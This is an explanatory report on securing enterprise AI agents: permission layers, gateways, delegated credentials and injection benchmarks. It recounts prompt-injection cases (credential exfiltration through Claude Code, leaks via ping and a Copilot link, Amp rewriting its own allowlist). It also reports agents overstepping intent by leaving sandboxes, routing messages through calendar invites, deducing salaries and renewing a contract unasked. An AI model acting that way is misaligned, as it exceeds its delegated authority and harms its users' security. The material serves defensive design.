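# Security architectures for AI agents in enterprise systems: custom designs and built-in restrictions

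## What an enterprise agent is and where its security can be enforced

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies use agents to process invoices, change program code, answer customers and search internal files. This requires access to real systems, such as a document folder, a mailbox or an accounting program, and usually a password or key for each. An agent's security architecture is the set of controls that limit the consequences of this access. Most companies still design or assemble their own controls (custom controls). Makers of operating systems, cloud platforms and agent products also supply some ready-made controls that the customer only has to configure (packaged controls). How much custom work packaged controls could replace depends on where in an agent system they can be placed and what they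 can block from there.

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". This discretion separates agents from older automation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent handle the same invoice. The employee notices an odd detail and asks someone. The program applies fixed rules and stops when the invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and may continue where the other two would have stopped.

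### One action through four layers

Anthropic's (2026) reply to NIST divides an agent system into four layers. The *model* produces the decisions. *Tools* are the functions it can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. The *harness* is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it context and passes on its tool calls. The *execution environment* is the machine, account, container or virtual machine in which the actions run.

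In this invented example, an invoice agent works for a clerk in a company's accounts department. It reads supplier PDFs and purchase orders and is allowed to make payments of up to 5,000 euros. One PDF contains instructions to change the supplier's bank details and email the supplier list to an outside address.

The clerk types a request to pay whatever matches its purchase order. The harness adds its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, then sends all of this text to the model, which often runs on the provider's servers. The model returns more text, including a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to run it with. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The harness reads the call and starts the tool in the execution environment, where the operating system looks up which account the tool's process belongs to and opens the PDF if that account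 may read it. The harness then adds the PDF's text to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until the task is done or the agent needs a person. Some turns later, the model returns a tool call to pay 2,400 euros. The tool attaches a credential and sends the request to the accounting system, which checks the credential, applies its own rules and writes the payment, the first change to any record in this process.

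Companies can place a control at each handover in this chain. The last control, the accounting system's own check, lies outside Anthropic's four layers and may be the most useful. OpenAI lists the affected system as a separate boundary and advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. In the 5,000-euro example, a limit inside the accounting system applies to every payment request, whatever route it took, whereas a limit inside the harness applies only to requests that pass through the harness. If the agent can also open a command line and contact the accounting system from there, it can bypass the harness limit. OpenAI's guide also warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself, and on a laptop it may run as an ordinary program.

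### Whose permissions the agent uses

The systems along the way check identities. A *principal* is an identity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions: a user, a service, or an agent that has been given its own identity. Agents often have no identity of their own. When the clerk starts the agent on her computer, the operating system runs every process the agent launches under her account. Those processes can open whatever she can open, including the payroll folder she needs twice a year and any keys that other programs have saved in her home directory. The operating system compares accounts with permissions and cannot distinguish an action the clerk wanted from one the model came up with.

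*How we contain Claude across products* describes a test Anthropic ran on its own staff. In February 2026 a researcher emailed an employee a routine-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs on the user's machine. Along with some setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network destinations would have stopped the attack.

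Two old rules of computer security address this. *Least privilege* means that a principal holds only the permissions its present task needs. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every protected operation, on every path to it. Both are harder to follow with agents than with ordinary programs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else. A phone app does one fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The agent needs different permissions for each request, so nobody can list them until the user has typed the request.

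Complete mediation requires deciding what to check, which can be hard. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot express "do not change bank details". Complete mediation also fails if even one path goes unchecked. Claude Code once asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but ran the network command *ping* without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code use *ping* to leak secrets inside an address lookup.

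### Three ways harm arises

The PDF in the invoice case contains a *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which the model may follow as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the document as text in its context. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a *confused deputy*, because someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Whoever wrote the PDF has no right to edit supplier records, but the agent does, so the accounting system receives a valid request from the clerk's account. Something similar happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of eleven cases that Christodorescu and colleagues collect. An attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot searched for private data and encoded it in a harmless-looking link, which sent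 the data out when the user clicked it.

Telling a model to ignore all instructions in documents would not work, because some of them are legitimate. An invoice may include an instruction to quote a reference number with the payment, and a good agent follows it. The same paper makes this point about tool documentation, which is meant to change what the agent does. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on where it came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents keep poor track of the source.

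The attacker controls a *compromised tool*, whereas the file reader in the PDF case works properly but delivers bad content. Anthropic points out that a compromised tool is dangerous both because it runs code and because its output goes straight into the model's context, where it can carry injections. Remote tools are riskier than local ones because their operator can change them after the customer has approved them, while a company can inspect a locally installed tool and pin it to one version.

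An agent can also overstep what its user intended without being attacked. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invite. The user granted calendar access, so every permission check passes. In another of its examples, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it is allowed to read. These are illustrations, but Anthropic's engineers also report having seen Claude models leave a sandbox (a boundary on what a program can reach) to finish a task. OpenAI's guide describes a case that applies to the invoice agent, in which an agent renews a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, but the renewal is a contract that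 nobody asked it to sign.

Other lists differ slightly. NIST adds models with deliberately planted backdoors, and Anthropic's engineers include misuse by the agent's own user.

### How often injections succeed

Developers train their models to resist injections, and the best models now resist them well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record by a company that tests AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and draws its attacks from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described one such large competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the late-2026 results for injections hidden in content. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4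 Carbon 2.5%, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download and run, failed 94.3% of the time.

Anthropic developed a benchmark with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces. According to Anthropic's results, reported by TechFeed, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The 2.0% is lower than the score of the tracker's leader, so the two tests probably differ in their attacks or set-up, and their scores can't be combined into one ranking.

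The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's report of no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3% (the usual 95% bound, if each scenario counts as one independent trial). An attacker can also send as many PDFs as they like, so the success rate over 15 attempts is a better figure for planning. If that 2% rate carried over to real offices, an attacker who sent 15 variants to each of 1,000 companies could expect to hijack about 20 agents.

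Whether it carries over is uncertain, because a success rate depends on the attacks used as well as the model. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, built on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, achieves higher success rates against every provider's leading models than other tests do. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but NIST reported a similar gap between tests in January 2025, when newly written attacks succeeded 81% of the time and baseline attacks 11%, on a model that is now outdated. The delivery route also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, as an attack hidden in an invoice would.

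### Enforced and advisory controls

All these percentages describe the model. The consequences of a failure also depend on whether the rest of the system has enforced or merely advisory controls. An *enforced control* holds whatever the model decides, while an *advisory control* only instructs the model or recommends something. For example, a rule in the accounting system that rejects payments above 5,000 euros is enforced, but a sentence in the harness telling the agent never to pay more than that is advisory. A second model that reviews each payment and flags odd ones is also advisory if its warning does not block anything. If it can block payments, it is still a probabilistic check. Christodorescu and colleagues object that if a model guards access correctly 99% of the time, attackers can search for the remaining 1%, and that nobody can prove a language model will always apply a policy.

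Where a control is placed also matters, because a rule that the agent can rewrite is advisory in practice, however strictly the software applies it. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking. Injected instructions got the agent to add commands to that list.

Advisory controls are still useful. No payment limit would have caught the subscription renewal, because the amount was acceptable, but a model that flagged it as a new commitment for the clerk to review might have. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically, which seems right.

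The guide also separates an *attempted action* from a *completed effect*. In its example, text in a code repository tells a coding agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may try, and waste some time, but if the repository's rules block the change, production stays as it was. Suppose, however, that the invoice agent runs under the clerk's account, that she may edit supplier records and send email, and that the accounting system enforces the 5,000-euro limit. The change of bank details goes through because the limit covers only payments. After that, the money for every genuine invoice from that supplier, each below 5,000 euros, goes to the attacker. The agent also emails out the supplier list. Blocking that email would stop the sending, but the list would already be in the model's context and could still leave through any other permitted channel.

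## What companies build for themselves, and why

Sierra, Brex and Uber have each published an account of how they secured agents that work on their internal systems. Sierra sells customer-service agents to other businesses, Brex provides company cards and expense software, and Uber runs its rides and deliveries on more than 10,000 internal services. All three started with some ready-made parts but ended up writing their own checkpoint between the agents and the systems they act on.

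### Three in-house designs

In spring 2026 every team at Sierra wanted to connect its agents to the systems it used, such as the customer database for salespeople, the applicant tracker for recruiters and the data warehouse for engineers. Roughly one and a half engineers built a single *tool gateway*, a service between agents and tools that checks each call against policy before passing it on. This spared each team from writing its own connections, with separate permissions and logs. persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026), an early draft of Sierra's official post, describes the work week by week. The gateway connected one service in its first week and 45 by July, when 89% of the staff used it weekly.

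Sierra's engineers built much of the system from existing parts. They used the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools and data sources, along with an open-source MCP library and the MCP servers that vendors such as GitHub supply for their own products. A platform that Sierra already used for internal administration handled sign-in and permissions. For document search, the engineers used another team's system, because one they built quickly themselves would have needed constant upkeep.

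The most elaborate part that Sierra's engineers wrote themselves protects the confidential customer data its staff handle every day. The engineers feared that an agent would copy one customer's internal procedures into another customer's set-up to save time. Sierra's production systems keep customers apart, but a chat channel or an internal document may mention any of them. The gateway therefore tags each tool's response with a level of sensitivity and the customer it concerns, if there is one. Ordinary code first lists the customers the text might concern, a fast model narrows the list, and a slower model decides. If the agent then tries to read sensitive data about a second customer in the same session, the gateway blocks it. An employee with a good reason, such as investigating an incident, can approve the access outside the agent's session, and the gateway logs the approval. The agent's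 model can't overrule the block, but the block depends on two other models tagging the data correctly. The engineers report some false alarms and give no figure for misses.

They also added a way to switch off or replace vendor tools they considered dangerous. Someone at Sierra wanted to analyse how customers use one of its features, which would have meant letting agents read each customer's raw content. Instead, a separate model rewrites each question in its own words to make sure it is harmless, and the gateway then answers with a summary about one customer at a time.

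Brex used an existing open-source harness, OpenClaw, and built its own network control around it. Franceschi (2026) explains in *CrabTrap* why existing security products weren't enough. MCP gateways check only MCP traffic. A model provider's guardrails work only with that provider's models and are hard for customers to adapt to their own policies. Nvidia's OpenShell limits which network destinations each sandbox can reach, but Brex wanted finer control over every request from every agent.

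Brex built CrabTrap, a proxy server that an agent's outgoing web requests pass through. It first compares each request with fixed rules about addresses and request types. If no rule matches, a language model checks the request against a plain-language policy for that agent and allows or denies it. In one production use, fewer than 3% of requests reached the model. Brex also built a tool that drafts a policy from an agent's past traffic, and another that replays old requests against a new policy to show which decisions would change. Franceschi reports that policies drafted from a few days of traffic agreed with human judgment on "the vast majority" of test requests, but gives no number.

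The design has gaps. A setting directs the agent's software to the proxy, but software that ignores it can connect directly to the internet unless the company also adds firewall rules, which Brex describes as an optional extra layer. The judging model receives only the first 16 kilobytes of a request's body, with a warning if the text is incomplete, so it could miss data later in a long upload. Brex calls the tool experimental.

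Sierra ran into the same limit of MCP that Franceschi describes. GitHub's MCP server offers hundreds of tools, and agents spent a lot of time searching through them and filled their context with long responses. The agents worked better with GitHub's command-line program, which connects to GitHub directly and bypasses the gateway. Sierra let its internal agent use the program, but with a separate key that gives read-only access to certain code repositories. GitHub itself enforces this restriction by checking the key on every request.

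Uber's main difficulty was identity. It already had a zero-trust architecture, in which every request must carry proof of who sent it, even inside the company's own network. That architecture recognised people and running programs, but an agent working on someone's behalf fits neither category. According to InfoQ (2026), Uber added a registry that records which agent belongs to which running program, and a token service that checks this record and issues a short-lived credential each time one agent or service calls the next. An MCP gateway then checks access to tools and removes sensitive data where necessary. According to ZenML's *Agent Identity and Access Management for Production AI Systems* (2026), each credential identifies the whole chain of actors behind a request, and Uber connected the token service to SPIRE, an open-source system for proving the identity of running programs. SPIRE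 gave Uber a ready-made way to establish which program was calling, but Uber had to write the part that establishes whom the program was acting for and through which other agents.

Other companies have written about single parts of their security designs. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions, built a broker that keeps passwords and keys away from its agents. Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, argues that sandboxes and network limits stop mattering once an agent can read a key. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, reports that Amazon's central registry scans agent configurations for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

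None of this shows how common such designs are. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* reports figures from a conference talk by Uber staff: 60,000 agent runs a week, more than 1,500 agents active each month, and over 90% of some 5,000 engineers using AI tools monthly. Like Sierra's 89%, these are a company's counts of its own use. The companies that publish such accounts are also unusual. They are software companies with engineers available for this work, and they publish partly to recruit more (Franceschi's post ends with an invitation to apply). A company that bought a product and configured it has little reason to publish an engineering post about it.

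### What the filings to NIST add

A wider group answered NIST's request for information in March 2026. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Most commenters thought the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

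Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026) that respondents filed over 80 substantive comments. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one for agents. The filings most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. Many also asked for separate agent identities with narrow credentials and for a policy layer outside the model with fixed rules. Sierra, Brex and Uber built their own versions of most of these measures, which suggests that the problems they were solving were not unique to their businesses.

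The respondents were mostly companies that make or sell parts of agent systems, along with their trade associations. They included model developers, cloud platforms, security vendors, consultancies and a few university groups. Few respondents mainly buy such systems. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank that Wallsten and Lam list under its own name, and other banks responded through their associations. Many respondents recommended what they sell. Okta, an identity company, asked for agents to have full digital identities. GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended virtual machines over containers. These recommendations may well be right, but a count of them partly measures how many vendors of each kind filed.

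The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading model developers, was among those arguing that model defences are not enough and that an agent needs at least one enforcement layer with fixed rules outside the model. This recommendation carries more weight coming from the Forum because its members would presumably prefer to say that their models are safe on their own.

The filings contain less about the defences companies run. NIST published comments without redaction and told respondents to leave out confidential business information, which often includes the details of a working security system. Filings from a self-selected group can show which problems and missing parts the industry agrees on, but not what share of companies build their own controls or whether those controls work better than bought ones.

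### Which reasons a better platform would remove

The accounts and filings suggest six reasons for custom work. The easiest to remove is the lack of a separate principal for agents on existing platforms. Sierra's gateway at first recognised only employees. In the eighth week the engineers also needed service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. More and more automated jobs were using agents, and these jobs ought not to run under one employee's name. The engineers replaced "user" in their code with "principal", so that both kinds of account got the same logging. Uber's token service meets a related need. Neither design depends much on the company's line of business, so a platform could supply both.

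Uber had already changed its identity system in 2025 when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project in February 2026 to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. Managing agents' identities is still a gap. The recommendations from a May NIST workshop with more than 400 participants included better management of agents' accounts and credentials, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Even if platforms close this gap, companies will still have to decide which agents get an account and who is responsible for each one.

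A second reason is that permissions are spread across many separate business systems. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that before MCP, teams at Uber wrote hundreds of one-off connections that nobody else could reuse. A shared protocol removes most of that duplication. ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem* explains that five AI products and ten tools need fifty separate connections without a common protocol, but only five clients and ten servers with one. The protocol was the easy part of the work at Pinterest. Most of the effort went into a registry of servers, two layers of authorisation, deployment and monitoring, all of which a platform could also package.

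A vendor would find it hard to supply knowledge of the systems an agent connects to. Sierra's engineers could set up a connection to a product they never used themselves, but they could not tell whether it worked properly, so they appointed an owner for each service from among its users. For the applicant tracker, they wrote four versions of the tools in one week before they found a good balance between the number of tools, their flexibility and their permissions. A vendor selling to thousands of companies could do some of this work once for all of them, at least for popular products, but only Uber can do it for Uber's 10,000 internal services.

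Tool protocols also offer only coarse control over access. In its filing, Anthropic gives the examples of an agent that needs to read only some email and one that needs to pay only certain recipients, and calls protocol support for such limits uneven. Better standards could fix this where the limit depends on a single call, such as which mailbox to open or whom to pay. GitHub's read-only keys already enforce a limit of this kind.

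Sierra's rule about customers is different because the gateway must let an agent read either customer's file but not both in one session. No list of permitted tools can express that. To enforce it, a platform would have to track what the agent has already read and have a record of which data belongs to which customer. Sierra's production systems have this information, but its chat channels don't, so Sierra resorted to models for the tagging.

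Products also differ in what their agents can reach. Anthropic's own products include agents that browse the web, agents that edit code on a developer's machine and kits for building others. Anthropic argues in its filing that a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can change production systems. That difference in risk will remain, although a platform could offer several levels of protection. Some of the work that product differences cause is less necessary. Sierra's engineers had to get their gateway working with agent programs that used the same protocol differently, for instance in when they reused a session and which tool names they accepted. The engineers write that this did not take much time, because agents are good at such debugging, but a stricter standard with a shared test would spare each company most of the work. Brex avoided much of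 the problem by checking ordinary web traffic, which looks the same whichever product produced it.

The lack of an agreed measure of security is a weak reason for a company to build its own system, because it makes home-made systems hard to verify as well as packaged ones. Anthropic argues in its filing that the field has enough security technology but lacks tools to assess how secure a particular system is, so a realistic assessment currently takes custom engineering every time. Sierra publishes figures for how many of its staff use the gateway, and Brex reports how often the judging model had to step in, but neither gives the rate of successful attacks before and after it introduced its system. A company may reasonably build its own because its engineers understand and trust their design, but their trust isn't evidence that the design is safer.

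A platform vendor could not settle this alone, because customers would have reason to doubt a test written by the seller. In filings to NIST, Google asked for benchmarks made for agents, and researchers at Princeton asked for ways to evaluate reliability, arguing that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, trade groups for banks and software companies asked for reference implementations, among other things. These are complete worked designs that others can copy. Companies that copied the same design would share its weaknesses, but with many companies using it, someone would be likely to find them.

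The last reason, that business rules differ, would apply whatever platform a company used. Someone at Sierra had to decide that an incident investigation justifies reading two customers' data together. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, described in its filing an agent renewing a million-dollar contract without any human checkpoint. That would be unacceptable at one company but might be routine at a much larger one. A platform can require approval above a certain amount, but the company has to set the amount.

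Brex's policy builder comes closest to automating this decision, since it infers the rules from what an agent already does. Franceschi found that editing such a draft worked far better than starting from a blank page. However, agents sometimes do things they shouldn't be allowed to do. Brex found so much pointless traffic in its own logs that it removed tools from its agents. An unedited policy drafted from that traffic would have permitted the pointless requests too, so a person still has to review the draft and remove permissions the agent shouldn't have.

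### Whether controls become more bespoke towards the product

Anthropic's filing offers a general explanation for custom work. It argues that controls become "more bespoke and more dependent on the specific product and use case" as they move from the model layer towards the finished product. Training a model to resist injections helps everyone who uses the model, and outsiders can test it in a standard way. Controls in the product depend on who uses it and how, so they are harder for outsiders to standardise. Anthropic therefore recommends that NIST concentrate on evaluation and definitions at the model layer, and enter the product layer only with a clear theory of what standards there would achieve. Anthropic sells agent products and would have to follow any product-layer standards itself.

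Parts of the engineering accounts fit the claim well. Sierra built its customer tags and summary tool for its particular business, and another company would have little use for them as they stand. The approval step is also specific to Sierra, since only Sierra knows which departments have good reason to view data from more than one customer.

Some custom controls, such as Uber's credentials for each hop, TRM Labs' broker and Brex's proxy, do general jobs that have little to do with any one product. Brex published the code for its proxy, CrabTrap, expecting that other companies would run it in front of different agents and would need to rewrite only the policies. Even Sierra's gateway consists largely of sign-in, logging and connections. Its engineers write that none of the pieces are exotic and that the work lay in accumulating many small services and decisions.

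The accounts therefore support a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The rules that a control applies are often specific to a company, whichever layer it works at, but the systems that apply those rules usually are not. Companies built these systems themselves in 2025 and early 2026 mainly because they could not find any for sale that met their needs, and vendors can change that. Uber cautions that design choices may vary between organisations, and nobody has yet shown that one company's system works well in many others. CrabTrap could become a test of this if enough companies adopt it and publish what they had to change.

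For the invoice agent, the company could buy a gateway that holds every change of bank details until a person approves it. The company would still have to decide who approves these changes and whether that person must phone the supplier first.

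## Agent identities and delegated credentials

When the invoice agent requests a payment of 2,400 euros, the accounting system receives the payment request and a credential, but not the clerk's original request or the model's intermediate text. The system has to use the credential to determine who is making the request, whether to pay and what to log. Companies usually have the agent use the clerk's login, a service account shared with other programs, or its own identity with permission to act on the clerk's behalf.

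### What the accounting system can know

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. An accounting clerk, for example, gives the agent her password, a key or the session already open in her browser, and the accounting system treats everything the agent does as hers. The *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) from the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains sign-in standards, calls this the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. The foundation's members report that private equity firms let AI assistants search files and email under a partner's login while examining possible mergers, and that insurers' agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. The members name no firms and give no numbers, so their reports don't show how common this is.

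If one of these payments is wrong, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent made it, because the log shows the clerk's name either way. Software for detecting stolen accounts also works less well, because it relies on each login belonging to one person with fairly steady habits.

A shared service account separates programs from people, but the log names only the account, not the clerk who asked or the agent that acted. The account also needs every permission that any of its users needs. Programs often sign in to such accounts with a static API key, a fixed string that works for whoever holds it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call such keys an antipattern for agents because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't prove who is using them. Newer kinds of credential can also last a long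 time. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen companies store agent tokens that stay valid for four months.

An agent with its own identity presents its own name together with the clerk's. The accounting system can then let the clerk pay 7,000 euros herself but limit her agent to 5,000. If the agent used the clerk's login, the system would have to apply the same limit to both.

| Arrangement | Identity the accounting system receives | What its log can record | Permissions that apply |
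|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The clerk | The clerk paid 2,400 euros | All of the clerk's |
| Shared service account | The account | A finance program paid 2,400 euros | All of the account's |
| Own identity, on the clerk's behalf | The agent and the clerk | The invoice agent paid 2,400 euros for the clerk | Those the clerk has delegated to the agent |

Some jobs, such as a nightly search for duplicate invoices, are not done on behalf of a user. An agent can do these under its own identity alone. This still differs from using a shared account, because each agent has its own name and permissions.

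### From sign-in to payment

*Delegation* means that a user or system passes part of its authority to an agent, under stated limits. The usual standard is OAuth, which lets a user grant software limited access to a service without giving it a password. Instead, an *authorization server*, often part of a company's sign-in system, issues the software an *access token*, a piece of data that lets its holder do certain things for a certain time.

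Kasselman and colleagues, who work at six companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud division, propose no new protocol for agents. They wrote their paper as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and it explains how to combine OAuth with other existing standards. OpenAI's guide adds a token for the task as a whole. Together, the two proposals would handle the invoice payment like this:

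1. The clerk signs in through her browser and approves the agent's request to pay invoices that match their purchase orders. The authorization server sends a one-time code through the browser to the agent's *runtime*, the running program that contains the harness.
2. The runtime sends the code back and proves its own identity with a separate credential. Someone who had copied the code could not use it without that credential.
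3. The authorization server issues a task token. This carries the *task grant*, the authority delegated for one task with its scope, conditions and expiry, and ties it to both the clerk and the runtime.
4. When the model calls the payment tool, the runtime exchanges the task token for an access token that works only at the accounting system, only for making payments and only for a few minutes.
5. The accounting system checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, which system it is for and what it permits. It then applies its own rules, such as the 5,000-euro limit, before it pays and logs both identities.

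The access token from step 4 could contain these fields:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | company-login | The authorization server that issued the token |
| client_id | invoice-agent | The agent making the request |
| sub | clerk-17 | The person the agent is acting for |
| aud | accounting-system | The system the token is for |
| scope | payments:create | The operation the token permits |
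| exp | 10:25 | The time the token stops working |

The model should never receive the token. Kasselman and colleagues require this because a prompt injection could get the model to reveal or misuse it. An attacker could still steal the token elsewhere, and many access tokens work for anyone who presents them. The OpenID Foundation therefore recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes. The IETF draft also describes a stronger method, in which the runtime must prove with each request that it holds a matching private key.

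Another risk arises inside the accounting system, where one program may receive the payment request, a second may check the budget and a third may contact the bank. If they all pass along the same access token, copies can end up in log files and crash reports. The draft proposes exchanging the access token for a *transaction token*, which applies to one payment and fixes its details. Someone who stole the transaction token for the 2,400-euro payment could not use it to pay 4,900 euros.

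If the agent needs more authority partway through a task, the authorization server can ask the clerk directly, for instance through a notification on her phone. According to Kasselman and colleagues, clicking "approve" in the agent's own window is not enough unless the authorization server turns that approval into a grant. They also acknowledge that the existing standard for such phone requests doesn't fit mid-task requests well.

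### Proving which program is asking

In step 2 the runtime needs its own credential. It could use a password stored in a settings file, but anyone who could read the file could then pose as the agent. *Workload identity* avoids the stored password by identifying a running program from facts about it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for this. When the invoice agent starts, a separate component checks the program and where it is running against the company's rules. If everything matches, the component issues a credential with the agent's name and a new cryptographic key. The credential is short-lived, and the system automatically replaces it before it expires.

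SPIFFE can confirm that the request comes from the company's invoice agent, but not that the agent is still doing what the clerk wanted. If instructions in a PDF hijack the agent, the credential stays valid because the same program is still running in the same place. Two agents can run the same program and model with different instructions and behave very differently. The OpenID Foundation points out that current systems have no standard way to express this difference. OpenAI suggests identifying an agent by a combination that includes its software components, runtime, task and often its session.

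The standards for agents are unfinished. OpenAI's guide of August 2026 still described the paper by Kasselman and colleagues as an individual draft. The IETF's workload identity working group then adopted it, and had replaced it with its own draft by 9 September. That gives the proposal more backing, but the draft is not yet a standard and can still change. The July version also leaves two difficult parts to others: how to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions, and how to write down the company's policy.

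NIST has no worked example yet either. In the project Booth and colleagues proposed, NIST would build one from commercial products, using standards such as OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, and publish a guide. The project would at first cover agents inside a company and exclude those from untrusted outside sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk for this November, reports over 600 formal responses to the proposal and still calls the project planned.

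### What MCP and identity products supply

*Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July, applies OAuth to the connection between agents and tools. Suppose the accounting system offers its functions through an MCP server. When the agent's software first contacts the server without a token, the server refuses the request, and its reply includes where to get a token and usually which permissions to request. The software must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other service.

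The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from passing the agent's token to another system. If the server needs data from the company's bank, it must get a separate token for the bank. Otherwise, a token that the clerk approved for one service could give access to others.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes six refinements to authorization in the July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them. They mostly clarify how established OAuth practice applies to agents. One applies when an agent uses many authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker may try to get the agent's software to send it a code issued by an honest server. To prevent this, the software must now compare the issuer's name in the response with the one it expected.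 But authorization servers don't have to include that name yet, and if the name is missing and the server never announced that it would include it, the software proceeds without the check. A related change in the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) bars agent software from reusing its credentials for one authorization server with another.

MCP authorization has larger gaps than this. It is optional, and its rules cover only servers that the agent reaches over HTTP. An MCP server that runs as a local program on the clerk's laptop usually takes its credentials from its environment instead, so it may use her saved keys.

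Permissions can also build up during a task. If the agent's token lacks a permission, the Model Context Protocol has the software request a new token with the old permissions plus the missing one. This spares the clerk repeated requests for approval. But an agent that has paid an invoice and gone back to reading PDFs may still hold a token that lets it pay, so an instruction hidden in a PDF could trigger another payment. A company that wants narrower tokens has to request them separately for each step, as in OpenAI's scheme.

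Companies can use existing products and protocols for some of this. Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID as a preview in 2025. It gives agents their own identities in Entra, the directory where many companies keep their staff accounts, so administrators can set access rules for an agent and name a person responsible for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can use. The protocol's blog describes the extension as stable. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* names Entra and Okta as identity systems that MCP servers can connect to under the July specification.

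These products can supply the agent's name and token, but the accounting system also has to read both the agent's name and the user's, and apply different rules to each. If it recognises only human users, the company still needs a gateway or custom connection in between.

### Combining four sets of permissions

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a task grant as a part of the user's authority, given under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. If the agent also has permissions of its own, its effective authority *E* is the intersection of four sets:

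*E = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ O*

*U* is the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may take, *T* the set the task needs and *O* the set the organisation allows. An action is permitted only if it belongs to all four sets. If the sets contain different limits, such as different maximum amounts, the lowest applies.

In this example, the clerk has asked the agent to pay a folder of invoices:

| Action | User | Agent | Task | Organisation | Result |
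|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a matching invoice for 2,400 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Pay a matching invoice for 7,000 euros | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Pay an invoice for another office | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
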